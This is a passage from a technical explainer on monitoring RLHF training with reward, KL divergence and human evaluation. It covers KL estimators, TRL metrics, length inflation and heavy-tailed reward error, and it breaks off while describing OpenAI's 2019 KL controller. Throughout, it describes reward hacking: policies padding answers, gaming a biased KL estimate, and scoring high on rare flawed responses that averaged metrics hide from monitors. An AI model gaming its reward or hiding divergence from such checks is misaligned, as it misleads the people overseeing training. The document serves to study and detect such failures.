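# Monitoring RLHF training runs with reward, KL divergence and human evaluation

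## What reward, KL divergence and human evaluation measure in an RLHF run

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write what people prefer. It suits tasks such as summarizing a post or answering an open question, where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as now one component of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, alongside imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

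Engineers monitor an RLHF run by watching reward, KL divergence and human evaluation together, because each measures something different. The run produces the first two as it trains. Reward is a score from a learned model of human preferences, and KL divergence measures how far the language model has moved from where it started. Human evaluation takes time and money because people have to compare fresh outputs and say which they prefer.

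### From human comparisons to a trained policy

The starting point is a language model that can already do the task passably, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. Such a model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Developers keep one frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. A second copy, the policy, goes on changing. ("Policy" is the general term in reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions. Here an action is a complete response to a prompt.)

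In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed paid labelers a Reddit post with two summaries of it and asked which was better. The summaries came from the current policy, the starting model, the posts' own authors and various baselines. The team released 64,832 comparisons. Such choices are noisy, and on a subset of the pairs the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

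The comparisons serve to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Builders usually take a language model and attach a small output layer for the score. To connect scores with choices they borrow the Bradley–Terry model, in which every item has a hidden strength and the stronger item wins more often, though not always. For two responses with scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a labeler prefers response 1 is

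P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network until the labelers' recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For a prompt x, a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, the loss to minimize is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

averaged over all comparisons. In words: score both responses, subtract the rejected one's score from the chosen one's, turn the gap into a probability, and take minus its logarithm. If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. A tie gives 0.69, and if the chosen response trails by 1 the loss is 1.31.

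The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change its result. The zero of a reward scale is therefore a convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. To interpret a logged reward of 3, readers need to know what scored 0. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. This makes it risky to compare average rewards on two different sets of prompts.

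Then reinforcement learning begins. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole response, and an optimization algorithm (in the early studies, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The process then repeats with the next batch of prompts. In the basic version of this loop, no person reads the responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained policies on 2 million responses each, using reward models that for some tasks were trained on only 5,000 human comparisons, so nearly all the scores were extrapolated from a small sample of human judgments.

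### The KL penalty

With the reward as its only guide, a policy can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual remedy is to subtract a charge for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt x and a response y, training maximizes the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the policy's probability of response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability of the same response, and β is the KL penalty coefficient. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a response, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts about 0.3 from the response's reward.

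The policy that exactly maximizes this objective has a known form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

In other words, the ideal policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted toward high-scoring responses. If the reference model writes two responses equally often and one scores 1 higher, then with β at 1 the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it writes it about 22,000 times as often. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing β by that factor. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore train different policies, and a β that worked with one may not suit the other.

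The KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler) is the average of that log ratio over the responses that the policy itself writes:

KL = average, over y drawn from π, of [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

KL divergence measures how much more probable the policy's outputs are under the policy than under the reference model, averaged on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7. At the start of a run the two models are identical, so KL is 0. Suppose the reference model later splits 50/50 between two answers and the policy splits 90/10. The log ratio is log 1.8, or 0.59, on 90% of the policy's outputs and log 0.2, or −1.61, on the other 10%, so the average is 0.37 nats. Training code cannot average over every possible response, so it estimates KL from the ones it samples. KL is not strictly a distance, though people often call it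 one, because swapping the two models in this example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. In the direction that RLHF uses, KL rises most steeply when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never have written.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. One is that it encourages varied outputs. Once training has found a high-scoring response, the reward alone doesn't discourage the policy from writing it every time. A policy that concentrates its probability on a few responses has a large π(y|x) for each of them and incurs a larger penalty, so the penalty works partly as a bonus for spreading probability across more responses.

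The other reason for the KL penalty is to keep the policy near the kinds of text the reward model was trained to compare, since there is little reason to trust its scores on very different text. Much of that training text comes from the starting model and closely related models, so a policy that stays near the reference model also stays near that text. The penalty had a third use in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, where labelers judged only the style and the penalty kept the writing coherent and on topic. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include a KL penalty against a reference model.

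### Why reward and KL cannot check the reward model

Reward measures how highly the reward model scores the policy's outputs, and KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Only human judgments of the policy's new outputs directly measure whether people prefer them.

A rising reward cannot show that the reward model is right, because the reward is that model's own output. If the model overrates some kind of answer, training will tend to find such answers because it maximizes the score, and the reward will rise just as it would for a real improvement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason to worry about robustness. (Anthropic's papers, including this one, call the reward model a preference model.)

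Testing the reward model before the run, on comparisons held out of its training, is a limited check because the optimized policy will write text that differs from the text in the test pairs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, when someone tries to remove a bias from a reward model, no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a real fix from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even if the testers know the true reward. A more basic and longer-known problem is that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons equally well, and collecting more comparisons does not settle which one is correct.

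KL has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't measure quality. One policy may have learned to summarize and another to ramble, yet both can have a KL of 10 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without improving anything, and that a very small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while KL stays low. KL alone therefore can't show whether the policy still behaves as it did or whether it has got worse.

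For a rigorous check, Bai and colleagues describe saving checkpoints (copies of the policy at successive points in training), having people compare their outputs, and checking the results against the reward curve. They explain that teams do this sparingly because it is slow and expensive. Human evaluation can also mislead. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who supplied its training data, because a good result then shows only that the policy has fitted those labelers' habits, which may not be what the researchers care about.

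### Goodhart's law and the case of length

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* traces the idea to Goodhart in 1984 and this popular wording to Hoskin in 1996. In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, called the proxy reward because it stands in for what people want. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising but true quality stays flat or falls. Gao and colleagues have measured how true quality rises and then falls as the proxy reward is optimized.

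Overoptimization differs from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones, on the same measure. An overoptimized policy can earn high proxy rewards on new prompts too, but those rewards no longer reliably reflect the quality they are meant to measure. Reward hacking is a related term for scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task.

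Length is the stock example. Labelers tend to like thorough answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model fitted to their choices may reward length itself. The policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the open model Qwen3 against a leading reward model. On the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, the larger version's answers grew from an average of 1,171 tokens to 2,343. On another benchmark, Alpaca-Eval, the smaller version's answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993 while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Yet the smaller version's score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 66.6 to 85.8. Both benchmarks are automated, and such conflicting results are a decent argument for human evaluation. The extra length was mostly unnecessary, since the smaller model reached 44.1 on Alpaca-Eval with 859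 tokens when Li and colleagues scaled the reward down for longer answers.

Builders of reward models know about length bias, and some have overcorrected for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school maths problem alongside a right one, which was sometimes concise and sometimes padded. An older model tended to favour padding. Several newer ones, whose training data had been curated against verbosity, tended to favour concise answers, even scoring concise wrong answers above wordy right ones. Li and colleagues used a reward model from this newer group, and their policies still learned to pad. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, checks before training also frequently failed to prevent length bias during training, so the team monitored length throughout the run and recalibrated the reward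 model when outputs grew longer without better results.

Penalizing a policy for long answers can cause problems even when the run looks successful by reward and length alone. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward while training a small Llama model. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its multiple-choice accuracy held. Neither the increased confidence nor the drop in open-ended accuracy appeared without the penalty.

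### From a reward gap to a predicted win rate

The usual summary of a human evaluation is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's response to another's. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, report that labelers preferred their smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated examples. (Win rates have length in them too. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and controlling for this took about 5% off the preference for them.)

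Reward and win rate come in different units, but the Bradley–Terry formula converts one into the other. If the policy's response scores Δ higher than the reference model's, the predicted win rate is

win rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

The reward gap between two responses predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one: 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Bai and colleagues also convert this gap into Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, at about 174 points per unit of reward.

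The formula can also be inverted to give the reward gap that corresponds to a win rate w, Δ = log( w / (1 − w) ), which is useful for monitoring. Suppose the reward has risen by 2 since the start of training, which predicts a win rate of 88%, but labelers prefer the new policy in only 60% of comparisons. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.4, so the labelers' preferences don't reflect the other 1.6 units of reward.

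A reward gap converts correctly to a predicted win rate only if it uses the reward model's raw score, before the KL penalty is subtracted, and in the units of the original fit. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to a variance of 1, after which a gap of 1 no longer corresponds to a 73% win rate. It is also safer to convert the gap on each prompt to a win rate and then average the win rates than to convert the mean gap. If the policy leads by 3 on half the prompts and trails by 1 on the other half, the mean gap of 1 converts to 73%, but the predicted win rate is 61%, the average of 95% and 27%.

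The prediction also depends on the reward model's calibration, which is how closely its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated as long as the text resembled the training data. The models were less reliable at picking the response people preferred when both responses scored high, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses.

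## A current training log: how KL is estimated and what its average hides

An engineer who wants to convert a reward gap into a predicted win rate has to take the right number from the training log, which contains more than one reward and more than one KL. TRL, an open training library from Hugging Face, is a good example because its manuals define each metric. The *PPO Trainer* manual covers PPO, the algorithm of the early RLHF studies. The *GRPO Trainer* manual covers group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later variant that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

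| Reading | Name in TRL | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | `objective/scores` | Mean score from the reward model |
| Reward after the penalty | `objective/rlhf_reward` | Raw reward minus β times KL |
| KL to the reference model | `objective/kl` | Total drift since the start of the run |
| KL to the previous policy | `policy/approxkl_avg` | Size of the latest update |
| Entropy | `policy/entropy_avg` | How widely the policy spreads its next-token probabilities |
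| Response length | `completions/mean_length` (GRPO only) | Average tokens per response |
| Clip fraction | `policy/clipfrac_avg` | Share of policy updates that PPO cuts back |
| Value loss | `loss/value_avg` | Error of the network that predicts reward |

### Reading the log

The raw reward is the figure to convert into a win rate. For debugging, Hugging Face recommends watching the reward after the KL penalty, which should keep rising if training works. The optimizer maximizes this quantity, but it can stay flat while both of its parts change. With TRL's default β of 0.05, a rise of 2 in the raw reward and a rise of 40 nats in KL cancel exactly, so the curve stays flat even though the policy has changed a great deal.

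The two KL figures are easy to mix up. KL to the reference model builds up over the whole run, while KL to the previous policy covers a single update and should stay small throughout, even though many small updates can add up to a large change. The clip fraction also concerns single updates. PPO compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that sampled it, and once that ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2, PPO limits further change in the same direction. *The post-training instrument cluster* (Von Csefalvay, 2025) offers a practitioner's rules of thumb that a clip fraction above 30% is a sign that updates are too large and one below 1% is a sign that they may be too small.

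Only PPO has a value loss, because it trains an extra network to predict how much reward a half-written response will earn. The value loss measures that network's error, and an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that it spikes when a run goes badly. GRPO has no such network and uses the group's average reward instead.

Falling entropy means that the policy is settling on fewer phrasings. TRL's PPO log has another entropy figure, `objective/entropy`, which is summed over the whole response and so tends to rise when responses get longer. The PPO list doesn't include response length, which is strange given how often policies learn to pad. The GRPO list has the mean, minimum and maximum length and the share of responses that reached the length limit. Von Csefalvay suggests measuring the starting model's response lengths before training and investigating any change of more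 than 30% in the mean. The Qwen3 policy that doubled the length of its answers would have passed that threshold well before the end of its run.

TRL also prints sample responses with their scores. In the manual's example, a summary of a post about unwanted feelings for a friend scores 3.92, and a summary of a post about blasting "Gangnam Style" in revenge scores 6.84. The higher score doesn't show that the second summary is better, because the reward scale's zero point can differ between prompts.

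All judgments of the outputs in the table's metrics come from the reward model. To show that its PPO code works, Hugging Face used another language model, GPT-4o mini, as a judge. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the starting model's.

### Estimating KL from samples

KL is defined as an average over every response the policy could generate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible responses of 53 tokens, TRL's default length for PPO. That is too many to sum over, so training code estimates KL by averaging over the responses it has just sampled.

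Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three ways of doing this. Take a sampled output y and let r = π_ref(y) / π(y), the reference model's probability of it divided by the policy's. The estimators are

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

k1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL. To see what the others do, suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true KL is 0.5 × log 2 + 0.5 × log(2/3), or 0.144 nats.

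| | Sample is A (r = 0.5) | Sample is B (r = 1.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

Both k1 and k3 average to the true value, while k2 averages 12% too high. Single k1 readings range from −0.41 to 0.69, and single k3 readings stay within 0.05 of the true value. k3 is k1 plus r − 1, and since r averages exactly 1 over the policy's own samples, the added term doesn't change the average. k3 varies less because r − 1 is high whenever −log r is low, so their variations largely cancel. k3 also can't go below zero, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

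How much k3 improves on k1 depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single reading was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. When the true KL was 0.5, the figures were 2 and 1.7. k3 can also produce extreme readings. If the policy gives a very low probability to a token that the reference model considers likely, r is enormous on the rare occasions when the policy samples that token, and so is k3.

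Amini, Vieira and Cotterell's *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* uses a technique called Rao–Blackwellization, which falls between using one sample and computing a full sum. At each position, it replaces the value from the sampled token with the exact average over all the tokens the policy could have written there. This is possible because a language model already computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The text up to that position is still sampled.

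### When a logged KL is negative

True KL is never negative, but an average of k1 readings can be. In the two-token case, the average is negative about 17% of the time with ten samples and about 0.3% of the time with a hundred. At the start of a run, when the true KL is close to zero, a few small negative readings are only noise.

A k1 average that stays negative batch after batch usually points to a bug. The log ratio estimates KL only if the outputs are sampled from the policy's own distribution. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, an older guide, describes two settings that violate this condition. Top-k sampling restricts the choice to the k most likely tokens, and a minimum length forbids the token that ends a response until the response is long enough. If such a setting made the generator in the two-token case always pick B, every k1 reading would be −0.405, and subtracting β times that negative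 number would add to the reward. The policy could then earn reward by pushing the KL estimate further down, which the FAQ warns can be much easier than learning the task. It recommends turning these restrictions off and sampling from the policy's full distribution.

Nobody would notice the error if the log contained only k3, because a generator that always picks B gives a k3 reading of 0.095, which is plausible but wrong. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the manual page for another library's version of k3, warns that on tokens from any source other than the policy, the result stays nonnegative but no longer estimates KL in either direction. That is a decent reason to log k1 as a diagnostic even when training uses a different estimator.

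Some mismatch remains even with plain sampling. Many teams generate text with fast, separate software such as vLLM, and Hugging Face notes that the outputs of such software can differ subtly from those of the training code, even though the two are mathematically the same. TRL corrects for this by default.

### Per token and per response

A response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Similarly, KL per response is the expected sum of the KLs at each token (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). A reader needs the response lengths to compare a per-token log with a per-response log.

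The FAQ advises keeping KL between 0 and 10. Its sample settings cap responses at 32 tokens, so 10 nats is about 0.31 nats per token for a full-length response, roughly twice the drift in the two-token example. Over 1,000 tokens, 10 nats is 0.01 nats per token, so a policy that stays within the limit has barely moved, on average, at each position. Even 0.05 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 2,000-token response.

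TRL uses both conventions. Its PPO trainer sums the per-token figures over the response before multiplying by β, while its GRPO loss averages them over tokens, so the same β has a different effect in each trainer. Experienced people overlook this difference. For example, von Csefalvay's sample monitoring code warns when KL exceeds 0.5, and it applies the same default threshold to PPO's KL to the reference model, GRPO's KL and the KL between consecutive policies.

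Length can also move the per-response figure by itself. If a policy's answers grow from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 and its drift per token stays at 0.01 nats, KL per response goes from 10 to 20. (Even with matching units, KL can't rank different optimization methods, because some use up far more of it than others for the same improvement.)

### The estimate as a penalty

When KL is also used as a penalty, the training code needs its gradient to determine how to change the policy to reduce KL. An estimator with the right average often has the wrong gradient, because changing the policy also changes which outputs it samples, and differentiating the formula for k1 or k3 leaves that out. Tang and Munos found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers.

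The two-token case shows the size of the error. If the policy gives A probability p = 0.5, the true KL increases at a rate of 1.10 nats per unit of p. Differentiating k1 gives +2 when the sample is A and −2 when it is B, which averages to zero, so a penalty built that way adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating k3 gives 1.00, which is the gradient of KL with the two models swapped. Differentiating k2 gives the correct 1.10, even though k2 gets the value of KL wrong.

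*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derive the same pattern. The second paper also proposes a hybrid that reports k3's value and uses k2's gradient, though k2's gradient is correct only when the samples come from the current policy.

The other way to apply the penalty is to subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO-based RLHF traditionally does. The optimizer then treats the estimate as a fixed number that lowers the response's reward, and no gradient passes through the formula. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 both ways. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with checkable answers, using β values between 0.05 and 1.

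| Where the estimate goes | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted from the reward | Correct gradient, stable | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse |
| Added to the loss and differentiated | Zero average gradient, often unstable | Wrong gradient, stable |

Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at a β of 0.05, the average relative improvements were 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, they were 16% and 4%. It is an open question whether the same ranking holds with a learned reward model, since every reward in these experiments came from checking an answer.

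The result should still worry TRL users who might switch the PPO trainer from k1 to k3. The trainer puts the penalty in the reward and uses k1 by default, which is the good combination. It also offers k3, and the manual quotes Schulman's remark that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator". That remark is fair for measuring KL, which Schulman was writing about. But when Shah and colleagues used k3 as a penalty in the reward, training collapsed at every β they tried.

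A faulty penalty can show up in the KL curve. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes training diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the KL estimate fell below zero and the gradients grew out of control. With k3 the gradients spiked, and with k2 they stayed steady. So a KL estimate that stays negative can also come from a penalty that doesn't pull the model toward the reference model.

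### From an adaptive β to none

The first RLHF experiments on language models adjusted β during the run to hold KL near a target. TRL once had a controller that did this and logged the coefficient. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that a rewrite of TRL deleted the controller and that practitioners have returned to a small fixed β or, for many reasoning models, to none. Open-instruct, the training code of the research institute Ai2, uses a fixed 0.05. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives 0.001 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. TRL's GRPO trainer now defaults to 0, and the documentation cites several studies that found the penalty inessential.

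A working controller adjusts β to keep KL near the target whatever the policy is learning, so pressure to diverge from the reference model shows up in β instead of KL. When β is fixed, KL can move and is informative again.

Lambert ties the shrinking role of the penalty to the source of the reward. Rewards from checking an answer are much less prone to overoptimization than scores from a reward model, so there is less need to stay near the reference model. GLM-5's recipe removes the penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 use no reference model. In tests for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version sets β to 0. In these long runs with many tool calls, the more pressing problem is the difference between the policy that generated the text and the policy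 being trained, which teams control by other means.

Some evidence favors keeping the penalty. Shah and colleagues also trained models on responses that were several updates out of date, a common way to save time in large runs. Some of those runs were unstable without a penalty, and using either of the two stable combinations helped. None of this evidence is much reason to drop the penalty when training against a learned reward model, where overoptimization is the main worry.

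A training run can log KL without penalizing it. Lambert shows a public open-instruct run that trained OLMo-2-7B with β set to 0 for about a million episodes. The log still recorded KL, which rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed, a pattern Lambert calls healthy. TRL's GRPO trainer, however, logs KL only if β is nonzero, so its default of 0 produces no KL curve. Setting β to a negligible positive number restores the curve but requires running the reference model as well.

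### What an average hides

The logged KL is an average, so it can be small even when the policy diverges drastically from the reference model in a few responses. This holds even if the estimator is right, the samples are clean and everyone agrees on the units.

Say the reference model writes a certain response once in a million times, and the policy has learned to write it 1% of the time. On that response the log ratio is log 10,000, or 9.21. On everything else the policy is about 1% less likely than the reference model, so the log ratio there is −0.01. The average is

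KL = 0.01 × 9.21 − 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.08 nats

Suppose a flaw in the reward model makes it score this response 500 above average. At a probability of 1%, the response raises mean reward by 5. With β at 0.05, the KL penalty offsets only 0.004 of that gain, and β would have to be about 60 to cancel it. The objective also keeps improving as the response's probability rises past 1%. Even if the policy produced this response every time, KL would be only log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. An ordinary 1,000-token response reaches the same total with an average drift of 0.014 nats per token.

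The average hides how much the logged values vary between batches. More than half of 64-response batches contain no flawed response, and in those the k1 estimate is −0.01. When a batch contains one, estimated KL jumps to about 0.13 and the batch's mean reward jumps by nearly 8. After smoothing, the two curves show reward climbing at almost no KL, which is also what a very efficient improvement would look like.

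### Heavy-tailed reward errors

How far this can go depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the chance of a score above t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed one, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

For light tails, KL does limit the damage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL of K can raise the mean reward by at most

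gain ≤ σ √(2K)

At 0.08 nats, the limit is 0.4 standard deviations. The proof starts from a general inequality. For any positive number s, the gain is at most K/s plus 1/s times the logarithm of the average of exp(s × reward), with rewards measured from their mean. For a bell curve, the second term equals sσ²/2, and choosing the s that minimizes the sum gives the formula. With a heavy upper tail, the average of exp(s × reward) is infinite for every s, so the inequality places no limit on the gain.

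In the same model, K also stops mattering once it exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model. With 300,000 comparisons, that ceiling is at most about 13 nats, and doubling the data raises it by only 0.7 nats. The model is stylized, but it gives another reason why no single KL limit suits every run.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high mean reward at an arbitrarily small KL while their true quality is no better than the reference model's. The construction extends the example of the flawed response. The policy behaves like the reference model almost always, but with a small probability it picks a response that scores above a very high threshold t. Suppose the reference model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and the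 policy picks such a response with probability 1/√t.

| Threshold t | Reference model's chance of exceeding t | Policy's chance | Gain in mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 1% | over 100 | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | over 1,000 | 0.034 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01% | over 10,000 | 0.0045 |

In successive rows of the table, the reward grows without limit and KL shrinks toward zero. This can happen because KL increases only with the logarithm of how improbable a response was, and heavy-tailed scores grow faster than that logarithm. If the extreme scores are errors, people would see no improvement in the outputs.

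The paper also shows that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty does lead to better outputs. Kwa and colleagues searched over token sequences for extreme scores from real reward models, and the results were consistent with light-tailed error. This is reassuring, but a search can miss a rare flaw. Reward models can also cause trouble without a truly heavy tail. Any real reward model has a highest possible score, but a single response scoring 500 was enough to cause the problem in the example above.

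### Chi-squared divergence

One proposed remedy is to charge for the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence does this:

χ² = average, over y drawn from π, of [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − 1

For the policy that writes the flawed response 1% of the time, χ² is about 100, where KL was 0.08. In the three rows of the heavy-tail table it is about 10⁸, 10¹² and 10¹⁶, so it rises as KL falls. It also limits the gain for any reward whose standard deviation σ under the reference model is finite, whatever the shape of the tail:

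gain ≤ σ √χ²

If all the other responses get the same score, σ in the example is 0.5 and √χ² is 10. The limit is therefore 5, which equals the policy's gain.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, build on this. They start from a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the reference model's outputs, and they speak of reward hacking when optimizing that proxy leaves the policy worse than the reference model. If the correlation is c and each reward is in units of its own standard deviation, then

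true gain ≥ (1/c) × [ proxy gain − √(1 − c²) × √χ² ]

The idea is to split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated error. The χ² term limits how much the policy can have gained from the error, so any gain beyond that limit must be real. Suppose ordinary responses differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy also has the flaw worth 500. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then 0.89, which looks healthy. The proxy gain and the error term are both 4.5 standard deviations, so the guaranteed true gain is zero, which matches the actual gain. Laidlaw and colleagues tested χ² penalties in four settings, including RLHF, and found that they prevented reward hacking better than KL penalties did.

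χ² is worse than KL for plotting. Its estimate is an average of raw probability ratios, so a few samples dominate it. A long response with a log ratio of 50 has a ratio of about 5 × 10²¹, which outweighs the rest of the batch. The estimate also still misses the flawed response if the batch doesn't contain it.

Simpler measurements detect the problem in the example more easily. Von Csefalvay advises against relying on KL alone, and the spread of the rewards is the obvious addition, since it goes from about 1 to about 50 in the example. TRL's GRPO trainer logs the standard deviation of the reward. The PPO list has only the mean, though older versions of TRL recorded the standard deviation and the whole distribution. Logging the largest log ratio in each batch and reading the highest-scoring responses would also help. Hugging Face's FAQ notes that some bugs are very hard to see in the metrics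 but obvious when you read the model's outputs.

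## OpenAI's 2019 experiments: a KL target, live human checks and two failures

In some of the first RLHF experiments on language models, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI logged reward and KL and also paid labelers to compare outputs from the current policy and its starting point while training was still running. On two of their four tasks, all three measures agreed. On the other two, labelers strongly favored summaries that the researchers thought were worse than human-written ones. A separate run with a sign error produced obscene text while the researchers slept.

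### Four tasks for GPT-2

The main experiments started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the two style tasks, the policy read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more, and labelers picked the continuation that was most "positive and happy" or most "vividly descriptive". In the two summarization tasks, it read up to 500 tokens of a CNN or Daily Mail article or of a Reddit post, then wrote up to 75. (The Reddit dataset goes by the name TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read".)

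Labelers from Scale AI chose the best of four responses at a time, so they compared more responses for each prompt they read. With the Bradley–Terry formula extended to four responses, the probability of choosing the first is exp(r₁), where r₁ is its score, divided by the sum of the four exponentials. This probability is 25% if all the scores are equal and 48% if the first leads each of the others by 1. The style tasks needed only 5,000 choices, and 20,000 gave no clear improvement. The main summarization models used 60,000.

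Before relying on people, the team tested the method on a known reward. It trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used the classifier's log odds that a text was positive as the reward. Because the reward was known, the researchers could estimate the highest average reward possible at a given KL by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million continuations, PPO was still well short of that limit, and longer training closed most of the gap. A policy can therefore reach a given KL with much less reward than is possible at that KL.

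The team also used the classifier to test training without a KL penalty. In the paper's samples, the resulting policy continued every excerpt with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The average score was about 8, meaning the classifier gave the text a 99.97% probability of being positive. The team then tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied output. This produced more varied gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", with the same average score. Variety alone doesn't keep text readable, and the KL penalty works better because it compares the text with a model of real language.

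Judged by reward alone, these runs would have looked excellent, but this kind of failure produces a high KL. For example, if the reference model gives each of 24 tokens a 1-in-1,000 chance, a policy that always writes that exact string has a KL of 166 nats.

### Holding KL at a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. This made the runs hard to compare, because a policy can earn more reward just by drifting further. For the style tasks, they therefore set a target KL and let β vary. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token over 24 tokens. For the summaries, they kept β fixed at 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news.

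The controller that adjusts β works in two steps:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

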